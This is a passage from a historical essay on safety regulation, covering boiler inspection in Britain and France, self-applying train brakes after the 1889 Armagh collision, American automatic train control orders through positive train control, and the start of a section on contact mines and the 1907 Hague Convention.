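The *Boiler Explosions Act 1882*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, required an owner or user to report an explosion to the Board of Trade within 24 hours or face a fine of up to £20. The Board could send an engineer to make a preliminary inquiry, or order a formal one by commissioners who included an engineer and a lawyer. The commissioners could enter buildings, summon witnesses, demand documents and make anyone they had summoned pay the costs. The Board had to publish the results. The reporting form included a question about who had last inspected or insured the boiler, so the inquiries could build up evidence on whether inspection worked.

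The Act did not require boilers to have safety valves, inspections or trained attendants. According to Hansard, Captain Aylmer, an MP, thought incompetent attendants caused most explosions and moved a clause requiring attendants to hold certificates, but the Commons rejected it. Hansard also records Lord Derby telling the House of Lords that bad boilers caused nearly all explosions. If he was right, inspection could have prevented many more explosions than Aylmer's certificates would have.

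Bartrip's yearly figures show that explosions had already fallen to 36 in each of the two years before the Act. Explosions averaged 42.5 a year and deaths 51 from 1878 to 1881, compared with 39 and 31 from 1882 to 1885. Deaths fell more clearly, but 71 of the deaths in the earlier period occurred in 1880 alone. The duty to report may also have brought to light small explosions that would previously have gone unrecorded.

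### Which country did better

Fressoz estimates that in the 1860s about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both France and Britain. Among insured British boilers, the rate was about 2 in 10,000. Insurers inspected boilers five times a year, once internally, whereas a French mining engineer made one external visit and mostly checked that the required devices were present. Fressoz concludes that the insurers did the engineers' job with greater resources.

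The British explosion rate depends on a guess about the number of boilers. The 483 explosions of the 1860s come to about 6 a year per 10,000 boilers if there were 80,000 boilers. Witnesses in 1870 put the number between 100,000 and 200,000, and at the higher figure the rate would be 2.4.

The French rate has a different problem in that it provides little evidence of how well the full French system had worked. Fressoz's yearly comparison begins in 1864, and in January 1865, under pressure from industrialists, the government abolished both the thickness rule and the yearly visit by a mining engineer. It kept the requirements for a second safety valve and a water-level indicator. The comparison therefore covers many boilers built to the old standard, but only about a year of the old inspections.

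The low rate among insured British boilers may also partly reflect which owners bought insurance. A witness told the 1870 committee that the firms paying for inspection already kept their boilers in good order. Insurers strengthened this effect by dropping the worst boilers, which then counted as uninsured when they burst. Mason told the Commons that no employee of a member of the Manchester association had died in an explosion, but members had volunteered for inspection and were probably more careful than most.

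The national rate fell as more owners bought insurance, which would not have happened if insurance had merely separated careful owners from careless ones. Hiller estimated that fewer than 20,000 boilers, at most about a fifth of the total, were under independent inspection in 1870. If those boilers had a rate of 2 and the country as a whole had a rate of 6, the rest must have had a rate of about 7. By the 1880s, insurers covered about half of all boilers. If inspection lowered the rate from 7 to 2, the national rate would have fallen to about 4.5. The recorded rate for 1882 to 1892 was 4.9.

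The match is encouraging but does not prove that inspection caused the decline. From 1865 makers began to replace wrought iron with stronger mild steel, and in the 1870s they adopted drilled holes and machine riveting. These changes alone could have produced much of the decline. Inspection probably prevented some explosions, since corrosion is easy to miss from outside and gets worse with time, but the figures cannot show how many.

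### Germany and the United States

Fressoz gives yearly figures for four countries between 1882 and 1892. Dividing deaths by explosions gives the last column.

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |

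Britain and France had almost the same rate of explosions, but French ones killed twice as many people. One possible reason is that the British Act covered any closed vessel holding steam or hot liquid, so the British count may include more small accidents. Germany did better than either, but Fressoz does not explore why.

The American rate was about four times the British one. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had offered the British combination of inspection and insurance since 1867, but according to Fressoz it did not attract enough customers to reduce the risk as the British companies had. Many American boilers were cheap ones in sawmills scattered through the forests, so inspectors would have had to travel a long way to each one. In France, too, the portable engines used to thresh grain in the fields were more dangerous than factory boilers. The same insurance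 scheme could therefore work well in Lancashire's dense mill towns and badly in a country where boilers were far apart.

Federal law in the United States covered steamboats but not factories. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote rules for building stationary boilers, called the 1914 code, and issued them in 1915. As a private society, it could not enforce them, so they became binding only where a state or city adopted them.

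### Did the standard slow innovation?

French industrialists complained in the 1860s that the thickness rule stifled invention and held back the country's industry. The rule did require very thick metal for large boilers with internal furnaces. In an official inquiry in 1860, French makers worried that British rivals could build boilers 30 to 40 per cent more cheaply, but they attributed this to cheaper coal and metal, larger workshops and more machine tools, and did not mention the safety rules. France also had fewer steam engines than Britain, but it was less industrialised overall and paid more for coal.

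Fressoz argues that the rules may even have encouraged invention. Writing them drew leading physicists into the study of steam. To calculate melting points for the fusible plates, they measured steam pressures with a glass tube twenty metres tall fixed to a tower in Paris. The formula also required thicker walls for wider boilers, which gave designers a reason to make boilers narrow. After 1850 the engineer Julien Belleville developed a boiler that heated water inside small tubes, and he advertised it as explosion-proof. The British navy chose Belleville boilers for its cruisers in the 1890s.

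The critics had a better argument about materials. Fairbairn thought that safety depended more on the quality of the iron than on its thickness, but the French formula required the same thickness for good iron as for ordinary iron. Makers had little reason to buy stronger plates if they could not make them thinner. The American steamboat law of 1871 avoided this problem by basing the permitted pressure on the strength stamped on each plate.

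Fressoz's evidence consists of a few inventions and the testimony of boiler makers, so it cannot rule out better designs that nobody in France tried to build. France abolished the formula in 1865, just as steel was beginning to replace iron in British boilers, so no one can tell how much the formula would have delayed the use of steel.

France then moved towards the British system. Manufacturers in Mulhouse formed an association of boiler owners on the Manchester model, and eleven more associations followed elsewhere between 1870 and 1900. An 1880 decree required internal and external inspections every year but did not specify who should carry them out. By the early twentieth century, the associations were inspecting about 30 per cent of France's 100,000 boilers.

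## Self-applying train brakes in Britain

Parliament left the safety of factory boilers to their owners for most of the nineteenth century, but in 1889 it let the Board of Trade order railway companies to fit passenger trains with self-applying brakes. The Board had been asking for such brakes for twelve years. Parliament acted less than twelve weeks after a collision near Armagh, in the north of Ireland, killed 78 people.

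### Two vacuum brakes

On early trains, several men worked separate brakes by hand. In 1877 an express ran into a gap where workmen had taken up the rails. An MP recounted in Hansard that some of its wheels were hot afterwards, some lukewarm and some cold, because four men had braked at different times. A continuous brake lets one person brake the whole train at once.

The two vacuum brakes had much the same parts. A pipe ran the length of the train, with flexible hoses between the carriages. A steam jet on the engine could suck the air out of the pipe. Under each carriage, a piston in a cylinder pulled the brake blocks against the wheels.

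In the simple vacuum brake, the pipe normally held air at atmospheric pressure. To brake, the driver sucked air out of the pipe, and atmospheric pressure pushed the pistons. A vacuum of 20 inches of mercury gives a pressure difference of nearly 10 lb per square inch, so a piston of 250 square inches exerted a force of about 2,500 lb. Letting air back in released the brakes. If the train came apart, air rushed into the broken pipe, and both halves had only the brakes the crew could work by hand.

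The automatic vacuum brake used the vacuum to keep the brakes off rather than to apply them. The engine kept air out of the pipe throughout the journey, with a vacuum on both sides of each piston, so nothing pushed the piston. *The Vacuum Automatic Brake*, an undated sales booklet from the Vacuum Brake Company, explains that when the driver let air in, it reached the underside of the piston. A small brass ball sealed off the space above, so the piston rose and applied the brake. The brake was fail-safe because a broken hose or other serious leak also let air in and stopped the train, whereas a fault in the simple brake could go unnoticed until the driver needed it.

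The automatic brake also had an override. To move carriages without an engine, a railwayman pulled a wire on each one, which let air in above the piston and released the brake.

The company said that twelve six-wheeled coaches on level, dry track could stop within 100 yards from 30 miles an hour and 250 yards from 50. These figures came from the seller, but the improvement was large. In tests for a royal commission in the 1870s, ordinary expresses had needed 800 to 1,200 yards to stop from just under 50 miles an hour.

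### The Armagh collision

On 12 June 1889 about 940 people, roughly 600 of them children, boarded a Sunday school excursion train at Armagh. In the Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, the inspector, Major-General C. S. Hutchinson, reconstructed the disaster that followed from witness accounts and his own tests.

The train had the simple vacuum brake. The locomotive depot had chosen an engine for 13 vehicles, but the station-master made up a train of 15. The driver, Thomas McGrath, had never driven on that line and at first objected. James Elliott, the clerk in charge of the excursion, arranged for the engine of the next regular train to push from behind, then cancelled this when McGrath said he could manage.

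The line out of Armagh climbed for about three miles, mostly at 1 in 75. The excursion left at 10.15 and stalled at 10.33, about 200 yards from the top. Elliott could have waited for the regular train and asked its driver to push. Instead, he decided to send the front five vehicles on to the next station, about a mile and a half away, and have the engine come back for the other ten.

The guard in the last van said he had put on his handbrake. Elliott told him to get out and put stones behind the wheels. William Moorhead, the assistant guard, then disconnected the brake pipe between the fifth and sixth vehicles, which released the vacuum brake on the rear ten. He put a small stone behind one wheel of the sixth vehicle and undid the coupling. The ten vehicles and their passengers weighed about 125 tonnes, so gravity pulled them down the slope with a force equal to the weight of about 1.7 tonnes.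 Only the stones and the handbrake on an 11-tonne van held them.

At first both parts of the train stood still. Then McGrath let the engine roll back slightly to get a start, and the front part bumped the rear. The carriages rolled over the stones and pushed the van downhill. Moorhead ran after them to couple the train together again, but fell twice. In the van, the guard and two passengers tried to turn the brake handle further.

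The regular train had left Armagh about 20 minutes after the excursion. Staff on the line separated trains by a time interval rather than by the block system, which keeps a train out of a section of track until the one ahead has cleared it. The driver of the regular train saw the carriages coming and slowed from about 25 miles an hour to about 5. By then the runaway had covered a mile and a half and, by Hutchinson's estimate, was moving at about 40 miles an hour. The collision destroyed the runaway's last three vehicles. By the time Hutchinson reported, 78 passengers had died, 22 of them aged 15 or under, and about 260 others had been injured.

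The collision also broke up the regular train, which had the simple vacuum brake too. Two pieces rolled back towards Armagh until the driver and guard stopped them with handbrakes.

Hutchinson repeated the climb with the same engine, a similar train and an experienced driver, and the train reached the top easily. The handbrake in the last van held ten vehicles even when the front of the train bumped them, so he concluded that during the accident the guard had not applied it fully or a passenger had meddled with it. He held Elliott most responsible, for not checking the brake and for calling the guard away from it. An automatic brake would have made those mistakes matter much less, because it would have held the rear vehicles as soon as Moorhead disconnected the brake pipe. Hutchinson wrote that it would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision.

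### Twelve years of advice

In 1877 the royal commission recommended a law requiring every train to have enough brake power to stop within 500 yards. The Board of Trade tried persuasion first, and on 30 August it sent all companies a circular setting out the conditions a brake should meet, including that it should apply itself in an accident. The Board could not compel them to comply, as a minister later confirmed in Hansard. An Act of 1878 made the companies report every half-year on the brakes they used.

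In 1879 the MP William Baxter called for railways to be compelled to fit efficient brakes. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that officials had investigated 1,234 accidents between 1870 and 1876 and thought that such brakes could have prevented or mitigated 952 of them. Several MPs who were railway directors answered him.

One director put the cost of fitting his line with the brakes at £75,000 to £80,000, plus £5,000 or £6,000 a year for upkeep. He denied that cost was the obstacle but warned that patent-holders would double their prices once the law forced companies to buy. The number of rival systems was a second difficulty. One director counted 40 or 50 kinds of brake, and the Midland Railway alone was using six. Carriages often ran over other companies' lines, so if a company chose early, its brakes might not work with its neighbours' engines.

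John Hick, an MP and director of the London and North Western Railway, "regarded all automatic machinery with distrust" and preferred equipment that needed a careful man's watchful eye. Another MP, Arthur Peel, dismissed the related fear that men would rely too much on a good brake as an odd reason for not giving them one. Some people thought the block system made better brakes unnecessary.

The directors had a reasonable case for delay while inventors were still improving their designs. Their case for relying on human care was weaker, since even a careful driver had no control over carriages that had broken away. Railwaymen seem to have wanted the device, unlike the American steamboat engineers who had resisted the Evans safety guard. Baxter said that drivers, firemen and guards were unanimously in favour of it.

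The minister responsible, Viscount Sandon, refused to legislate. He feared that a legal minimum would become the maximum, so that a company required to stop its trains within 500 yards would never look for a brake that could do it in 100. He also disliked the idea of a large body of inspectors and wanted directors to remain responsible for safety. He argued that published returns had worked for signalling. The ten main companies had used the block system on between 16 and 77 per cent of their lines in 1873, and on between 67 and 94 per cent by the end of 1878.

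Progress on brakes was slower. In 1881, according to Hansard, only 7 of 90 companies had adopted brakes that met the circular. A later minister, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, gave these national figures in an 1888 debate, also in Hansard.

| Compliance with the 1877 circular | Engines, 1880 | Engines, 1887 | Carriages, 1880 | Carriages, 1887 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12% | 54% | 7% | 59% |
| Partial | 15% | 39% | 29% | 31% |
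| None | 73% | 7% | 64% | 10% |

Hicks Beach also reported that one passenger had died from causes beyond the passenger's control for every 5.5 million journeys in 1874, compared with one for every 90.5 million in 1886. These figures are for single years, and signalling had also improved, so the brakes cannot explain the whole fall in deaths. Still, he could fairly argue from the figures that publicity was working.

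It worked badly on companies that did not mind criticism. Some bought brakes that the Board did not accept. According to Hansard, Baxter said that 2,706 carriages were fitted with them in the two years after the 1878 Act. The Manchester, Sheffield and Lincolnshire Railway, whose board had doubted the importance of brake power in 1877, kept a brake that was not automatic. In the 1888 debate, the MP Francis Channing described three accidents that followed. In July 1884 a train parted near Penistone, and its carriages ran on unchecked in one of the worst accidents of those years. In 1886 a runaway train at Penistone injured 23 people, and Hutchinson complained that the company had done nothing since the first accident. In 1887 one of the company's trains ran into another at Hexthorpe, near Doncaster. According to Channing, the impact parted the couplings and released the brakes, so the full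 weight of the train drove into the carriages ahead in a second, deadlier shock.

Hexthorpe also exposed a weakness in the returns. The company had reported using the block system on that line, but it suspended the system every year during Doncaster race week, when traffic was heaviest.

Hicks Beach promised legislation in that debate, but in March 1889 he told Channing that other subjects had to come first. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach later confirmed that the company that ran the Armagh trains had no engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board's conditions.

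### The Act of 1889

Six days after the collision, Hicks Beach told the Commons that he would consider a Bill if Hutchinson's report showed that an automatic brake would have prevented the crash. His first Bill also covered level crossings and wagon couplings. He withdrew it because of what he called "very large and persistent opposition" (Hansard) and brought in a shorter one, which became law on 30 August.

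The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* let the Board of Trade order a company to adopt the block system, to interlock its points and signals so that they could not conflict, and to use continuous brakes on all passenger trains. The brake had to be "instantaneous in action", with both the driver and the guards able to apply it, and "self-applying" whenever its continuous action failed, for example when a train came apart. It also had to be able to work on every vehicle, be in regular daily use, and be made of durable, easily maintained materials.

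The Act mostly set a performance standard. It named no maker and did not choose between a vacuum and compressed air, which the rival Westinghouse brake used. According to Hansard, Lord Balfour, who introduced the Bill in the House of Lords, said that several brakes already in regular use met all the conditions. Companies that had chosen different automatic brakes could therefore keep them.

This freedom meant that two companies could both obey the Act with brakes that did not connect to each other. One MP had asked for a uniform system in 1888 for this reason. The Act also set no stopping distance. Sandon had feared that companies would settle for a minimum, and the Act avoided giving them one, but a weak brake could therefore comply if it acted quickly and applied itself.

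### Compliance and cost

The duty began only when the Board issued an order to a particular company. If the company disobeyed, section 2 of the Act, as published in the Irish Statute Book, let the Board ask the Railway and Canal Commission to enforce the order. To help with the cost, the Act let companies borrow more, and the new lenders could rank ahead of existing ones.

A year later, the Board had still not issued orders to many of the main companies. The difficulty was mixed trains, which carried both passengers and goods, because most goods wagons had no continuous brake. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach told the Commons that inspectors had discussed with railway managers what exceptions to allow, and that most companies were already preparing to comply. Festipedia's *Day Log/1890-11-14* gives an extreme case, the Festiniog Railway in Wales, which ran passenger carriages with 70 to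 85 slate wagons behind them. The Board gave it some exemption from the Act, although its adviser thought the company should comply on brakes and the block system.

The Board of Trade gave the Great Northern of Ireland, the company involved in the Armagh accident, 18 months from November 1890 to comply. According to Hansard, the Board let it raise £60,220 for brakes, interlocking and the block system. That is about £111 for each of its 541 miles of line.

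The Highland Railway in Scotland was slower still. After a collision near Auchnashellach in autumn 1892, the inspector wrote, as quoted in Hansard, that a repetition would be "well-nigh impossible" once the company had obeyed its order. The order was due to take effect in August 1893, but the Board extended the deadline to the end of that year at the company's request. Because of these delays, and because more than half of all carriages already met the Board's conditions before the Act, comparing accident totals before and after 1889 would be a poor measure of the Act's effect. The inquiries into individual accidents are better evidence that automatic brakes saved lives.

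### Couplings and the American law

The Act did much less for railway workers. Men who coupled goods wagons often had to stand between them, and an MP said in the 1888 debate that buffers had crushed 244 men to death over seven years in the early 1880s. Channing tried to restore a rule on couplings to the 1889 Bill. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach refused because of pledges he had given when he introduced the Bill. Another MP blamed the owners of private wagons more than the railway companies for the opposition.

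The United States dealt with brakes and couplings together in the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which was mainly meant to protect workers. It required enough air-braked cars in each train for the driver to control its speed without brakemen, who otherwise had to climb along the roofs of goods cars to turn handbrakes. It also required couplers that locked automatically when two cars met and that workers could release without going between them. Like the British Act, it let the companies choose whose equipment to buy. They had until 1898 to comply, and regulators then extended the deadline to 1900. Coupling deaths per worker fell sharply as the new equipment spread, but collisions, falls and moving trains still killed many railwaymen.

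## Automatic train control in the United States

The self-applying brakes that Parliament required in 1889 stopped a train if its cars separated, but did not stop one whose driver missed a red signal. Automatic train control connected the signals to the brakes, so that a train would stop even if its driver did nothing. In 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated American railroads, ordered 49 companies to install it. According to Railway Signal Engineer's *Final Train Control Order Issued by I. C. C* (1922), the Commission said that head-on and rear-end collisions had killed 4,326 people between 1906 and 1921, about 270 a year.

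### From the signal to the brakes

In the simplest systems, a metal ramp stood beside the track near each signal, and a shoe on the locomotive slid over it. If the line ahead was clear, the ramp carried an electric current that kept the brakes off. If the signal was at stop, the ramp carried no current and the brakes were applied. A broken wire had the same effect, so the device was fail-safe against that fault.

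Many railroads disliked ramps because the shoe struck them hard at high speed. They preferred inductive devices, in which a coil or magnet on the track acted on the passing engine without touching it. The most elaborate kind worked continuously, with coils under the front of the locomotive picking up current from the rails, as Time's *Train Control* explained. A display in the cab showed the driver as soon as the line ahead cleared, so he could speed up without waiting for the next signal.

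The Commission's specifications, printed in *Train Control Ordered on 92 Roads*, allowed two functions. An automatic stop applied the brakes until the train stood still. Speed control applied them only if the train exceeded a set limit, and released them once it had slowed down. Speed control could therefore govern how a train moved after passing a restrictive signal, which a plain stop could not do. Such systems did not intervene below 20 miles an hour, on the theory that the driver could stop short of anything he saw.

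### The orders of 1922 and 1924

In June 1906, Congress asked the Interstate Commerce Commission to study signals and automatic train control, and the Commission sent it *Block-Signal Systems and Appliances for the Automatic Control of Railway Trains* (1907) the following February. For the next 13 years, the Commission tested devices and reported on them, but it could not require railroads to install them until the Transportation Act of 1920 gave it that power.

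The order of 13 June 1922 covered railroads with revenues of at least $25 million a year. By January 1925, each had to equip at least one passenger locomotive division (the stretch of line that an engine normally worked) and all the road engines that used it. According to *A Brief Overview of Legislation and Regulation Leading to Positive Train Control*, the order covered about 5,000 miles. It was mostly a performance standard, since each company could choose its own device, subject to the Commission's inspection and approval.

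The companies replied that the devices were still experimental and that the money would do more good if spent on ordinary signals, extra tracks and bridges over roads. The Commission agreed that all these were desirable, but said train control would still be necessary once the railroads had built them.

On 14 January 1924 the Commission ordered 47 of the original companies to equip a second division and 45 more companies to equip one each. Eighty-eight railroads petitioned against the new order. *I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order* (1924) reports that the Commission exempted three of the 45 added companies and in July suspended the order for the other 42. The Commission also changed its specifications to let an alert driver prevent an automatic stop.

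Commissioner Esch dissented, joined by two colleagues. He warned that the change might entitle railroads to another two years, because the law required that much notice of an order. Commissioner McManamy, who supported the majority, saw no legal basis for this. But in 1925 a federal court in New York, while upholding the train control order, gave the Delaware & Hudson until July 1926 to comply, for the reason Esch had given. By then, according to Railway Signaling's *The Train Control Situation*, only 8 of the 46 railroads still under the first order had finished a division.

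### Failures and false stops

Before the 1922 order, inspectors from the Commission and a railroad committee watched three ramp systems in daily use. Railway Signal Engineer's *Automatic Train Control Hearing Is Concluded at Washington* (1922) gives their results. A "false clear" means the device let a train continue when it should have acted.

| Railroad and period | Times an engine passed a ramp | Proper stops | Needless stops | False clears |
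|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago & Eastern Illinois, May–July 1921 | 232,793 | 156 | 295 | 6 |
| Chesapeake & Ohio, August 1921–January 1922 | 124,446 | 270 | 125 | 5 |
| Rock Island, May 1921–January 1922 | about 78,700 | 227 | 155 | 3 |

Further observations up to March 1922 brought the total to 15 false clears in about 660,000 passes, or one in 44,000. That rate overstates the devices' reliability, because nearly all the passes were at clear signals, where a false clear is impossible. Only about 3,000 passes were at ramps that called for a stop or for caution, so the devices failed about once in every 200 times they were needed. They would still have worked at nearly all the signals that drivers missed.

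Automatic train control stopped trains needlessly 832 times and properly 945 times. The needless stops were a nuisance rather than a danger, and half of them came from faults in the ordinary signals, which would probably have delayed the trains anyway.

The continuous systems that many railroads wanted were less mature. One such system, on a 54-mile line in Pennsylvania, had 368 failures in nine months, not counting a few false clears. The railroad's signal engineer testified that most of the faults were fixable.

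### Should an alert driver be able to prevent the stop?

Under the 1922 order, a driver could not prevent a plain automatic stop. The Commission reasoned that human judgment was "the factor which an automatic train-stop device is designed to eliminate".

The railroads wanted what they called a permissive feature, which let a driver approaching a stop signal keep the brakes off by operating a control to show that he had seen it. Drivers often had good reason to pass a stop signal, for example when directed by a hand signal, and a sudden stop could be dangerous for a long freight train on a hill. The railroads complained that the ban on the feature forced them to buy speed control, which was more complicated. Employee representatives agreed with them about freight trains.

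At the 1922 hearing, Commissioner McChord asked H. H. Orr, the signal engineer of the Chicago & Eastern Illinois, whether a driver might release the brakes thoughtlessly. Orr said a driver would have to do it wilfully. His railroad had used the permissive feature since 1914.

McManamy made the best case for the feature in 1924. He argued that drivers usually missed signals because of fog, smoke, illness or distraction, and that a driver who had not noticed a signal would not prevent the stop. He also argued that drivers rarely disobeyed a signal they had seen and understood. Esch thought that they often disobeyed such signals, and that the feature "nullifies the essential purpose of the automatic device". He pointed out that one of the railroads' main witnesses had called the feature desirable for operations but not for safety.

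A collision near Paradise, Pennsylvania, in November 1923 supports Esch's view. A freight driver named Huff passed a signal that indicated another train ahead and limited him to 10 miles an hour. He understood the signal and saw the other train about half a mile away, but ran into it at an estimated 25 to 30 miles an hour, killing one railroad worker and injuring seven. An alert driver like Huff could have kept a plain automatic stop from braking the train, but speed control would at least have slowed it.

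McManamy had answered that the use of the permissive feature had caused no collisions on the railroads that had it. This was weak evidence that the feature was safe, because only two railroads had long experience of it, and for most of that time they had it on little more than 100 miles of line combined. His argument about inattentive drivers was stronger. The feature kept most of the benefit of an automatic stop, as long as drivers did not start to operate the control out of habit.

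### Train control or more signals

The railroads gave the Commission these estimates in 1924. The figures for train control include speed control.

| Equipment | Cost per locomotive | Cost per mile of single-track line |
|---|---|---|
| Ramps | $1,020–1,360 | $1,120–1,180 |
| Inductive devices at fixed points | $1,300–2,500 | $1,080–1,705 |
| Continuous inductive devices | $2,400–3,400 | $1,160–4,500 |
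| Automatic block signals | none | $2,500–4,500 |

Esch accused many companies of choosing the most expensive kind of train control when cheaper ones would do. The Rock Island had equipped 165 miles of double track and 102 locomotives with a ramp system for $235,789, or about $715 per mile of track.

McManamy thought the Commission had neglected ordinary signals. About half of the lines used by passenger trains had no block signals to keep trains apart. The Commission had investigated 172 collisions between 1921 and 1923. Of these, 103 happened on lines without block signals, although those lines were much less busy. Only 34 of the collisions resulted from a driver's failure to observe a signal.

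Signals could have prevented more collisions in total than train control, but they would have had to cover many more miles. Putting them on the roughly 106,000 miles without them would have cost about $370 million, at $3,500 a mile, and could have prevented at most 103 collisions in three years. Train control on the 41,500 miles with automatic signals would have cost about $58 million, at $1,400 a mile, and could have prevented at most 34. By these figures, train control could have prevented about twice as many collisions per dollar. But some of the 34 collisions may have happened on lines with manual signals, and railroads would have put new signals on their busiest lines first. Signals also let a railroad run more trains, so they earned back part of their cost.

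### The British choice in 1922

A British government committee looked at the same question in 1922 and recommended a simpler system, according to *Train Control Approved by the British* (1922). The committee analysed 193 accidents over ten years and judged that train control could have prevented or lessened 71 of them. In 56 of these, a driver had failed to observe or obey a signal. Speed control was the best remedy for only three accidents, so the committee rejected it. Many British freight trains had power brakes only on the engine, so a speed limit safe for an express could be dangerous for a freight train pulled by the same engine.

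The committee preferred contact devices at fixed points. At a distant signal, which warns of a stop signal ahead, the device would sound a warning and apply the brakes, but the driver could release them at once. At a stop signal, it would apply the brakes fully, and the driver would need to take a distinctly different action to release them. This design was stricter than the American permissive feature because the brakes always acted before the driver could intervene.

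The committee put the cost at £4.66 million for 24,000 miles of track, or about $860 a mile at the exchange rate of the time. It recommended gradual adoption, but there was little enthusiasm outside the Great Western Railway, which already had its own system. According to *The Great Western Railway Automatic Train Control*, the later national standard developed from an inductive system that another company tried just after the Second World War. Britain therefore adopted magnets rather than the contact devices the committee had recommended.

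### The end of the orders

In April 1928, at the end of a new hearing, American railroads asked the Commission not to order any more train control. Railway Signaling's *Signal and Train Control Hearing Ends* (1928) reports that the railroads had spent $323.7 million on safety equipment since 1920, including $22.4 million on train control under the existing orders. Only 10 passengers had died in train accidents in 1927, compared with 2,371 people at road crossings, where train control did not help. The difference is enormous, although the comparison leaves out railroad employees and 1927 was an unusually good year.

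The New York, New Haven & Hartford said that it had no record of train control preventing an accident. The St. Louis-San Francisco had spent $243,658 on it, plus about $22,440 a year on upkeep, and saw almost no benefit. But 59 drivers on the Illinois Central said in sworn statements that the system's cab signals were safer than signals beside the track, because they were always in plain view.

The Commission issued its report and order, *Train-control devices* (1928), that November. Later histories record no further general order to install train control until 1947. Evidence from the hearing suggests that the Commission stopped because passenger deaths had fallen sharply and the railroads could point to more urgent dangers.

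The historian Mark Aldrich, whose *Combating the Collision Horror* (1993) covers the Commission's campaign, later made a similar point about modern train control. According to a summary of his book on railroad safety in Engineering Ethics Blog (2020), such systems would have made a difference in only a small percentage of accidents. Aldrich also considers economics a major influence on railroad safety. The railroads' behaviour in the 1920s fits this view, since they willingly bought signals that increased traffic but resisted devices that only enforced those signals.

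The Commission also began to accept systems that did not brake automatically. In 1930 the Pennsylvania Railroad won approval to use cab signals instead, according to *Railroad Communications and Train Control* (1994) by the Federal Railroad Administration, which later took over railroad safety. An alarm sounded when the signal became more restrictive, but the driver still had to brake. Railway Age's *Automatic train control* (1956) reports that in 1933 the Norfolk & Western removed train control from a line in Virginia and Maryland but kept the cab signals.

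### Maintenance and the Council Bluffs collision

The 1920 Act allowed the Commission to order train control, but not to make railroads maintain the trackside signals on which train control depended. Many companies installed or maintained these signals poorly. In 1937 Congress gave the Commission authority over maintenance and required railroads to get its approval before removing any signal or train control system.

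The Commission used the new power the next year to deny the Illinois Central's request to replace train stops and cab signals on 122 miles with better trackside signals. Railway Signaling's *Train Control Petition Denied by I.C.C* (1938) reports that the Commission conceded the change would save money, but held that the law allowed it to consider only safety. Removing train control was now much harder than avoiding it had been in 1924, when the Commission relieved 42 railroads of the requirement after hearing evidence about cost and need.

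Detailed maintenance rules followed in 1939. The Federal Railroad Administration credits them with making the equipment highly reliable, but it could still fail. On 23 October 1942, a rear-end collision between a freight train and an express-mail train injured 11 people on the Chicago & North Western near Council Bluffs, Iowa. The Interstate Commerce Commission (1943) found that the train control system had not worked as intended. It also found that the railroad was not enforcing, and employees were not obeying, the operating rules, which should have been the backup when the device failed.

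Two months later, on the same railroad, an express-mail train travelling at about 40 miles an hour ran into a passenger train moving at about 15. According to the Interstate Commerce Commission's *Report in re Accident at Dixon, Ill*, that line also had automatic train control. The two collisions show that trains could still collide where the devices were installed, but not how often the devices failed.

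### From train stops to positive train control

In 1947 the Commission required railroads to install train stops, train control or cab signals on any line where trains ran at 80 miles an hour or more. It estimated that this would add 27,156 miles of equipped line, but a railroad could comply by running its trains more slowly. By 1954 the three kinds of equipment together covered a little over 17,000 miles.

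Railroads then began to replace train control with systems that let one dispatcher operate the signals and switches over a long stretch of line. With the regulator's permission, they eventually discontinued the older equipment on more than 7,000 miles of line. Penn Central alone won permission to remove train stops from 1,720.7 miles (Railway System Controls, *PC Can Remove Train Stop on 1720.7 Road Miles*, 1971). Railroads argued that the equipment had worn out and that lines with it were no safer than lines without it. The second argument is doubtful, because the Commission had originally chosen lines with more traffic and a higher risk of collision for train control.

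Positive train control does more than most of the older systems. A computer on the locomotive compares the train's position and speed with its speed limits and the point where it must stop, and applies the brakes if the driver does not slow down in time. It can also enforce temporary speed limits and protect track workers. Drivers who are already braking properly do not need to prevent an automatic stop, so there is much less reason for the old permissive feature, which let them do so.

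In 1994 the Federal Railroad Administration worked with the industry and a signalmen's union to estimate the benefits of the technology. They identified 116 accidents in less than six years that it could have prevented, and the agency valued the savings at about $34.5 million a year. Equipping the whole network with a basic version would have cost about $859 million before maintenance, equal to about 25 years of savings. The agency concluded that a universal requirement was not worth the cost, and in 2004 it again found that costs exceeded the direct safety benefits.

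Congress required the system anyway in October 2008, a month after a commuter train and a freight train collided at Chatsworth, California. The collision killed 25 people and injured 102, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026). The law covered lines with passenger trains and busy freight lines carrying chemicals that are poisonous to inhale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. These lines totaled nearly 58,000 miles.

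The original deadline was the end of 2015. When most railroads were clearly going to miss it, Congress moved it to the end of 2018 and allowed extensions of up to two more years. According to doc.surf's *positive train control*, the system was working on all the required track by 29 December 2020, twelve years after the law passed. The railroads estimated that it cost more than $10 billion, several times the 1994 figure even after adjusting for inflation. The system does nothing to prevent deaths at road crossings, the danger that the railroads had stressed in 1928.

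## Automatic naval mines and the 1907 Hague Convention

American regulators wanted automatic train control because it could act when a driver did not. Fifteen years before they first ordered it, governments meeting at The Hague tried to restrict the naval contact mine, which exploded without anyone deciding to fire it. Their October 1907 agreement is still the only treaty on naval mines, according to *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), Chatham House's summary of a workshop for legal experts.

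### A mine with nobody watching

Some mines of the period needed a person to fire them. An electric cable ran from the mine to the shore, where a lookout closed the circuit when an enemy ship came within range. Merchant ships could pass safely as long as the lookout recognised them.

A contact mine exploded when a ship touched it, so nobody had to watch for targets. The people who laid it chose where to put it, but not which ship would set it off. In one common design, soft lead horns stuck out of the case, each holding a glass tube of acid. When a ship's hull bent a horn, the tube broke and the acid ran into a battery that had been dry until then. The battery then produced a current that set off the charge. Anchored mines floated below the surface on a cable fixed to a weight on the seabed, while unanchored mines drifted.

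Navies first used contact mines on a large scale in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, when they laid thousands around Russia's eastern ports. The historian Richard Dunley writes in *Mines* that the mines were hugely successful against warships but also sank neutral merchant ships. Some mines broke loose and drifted down the coast of neutral China.

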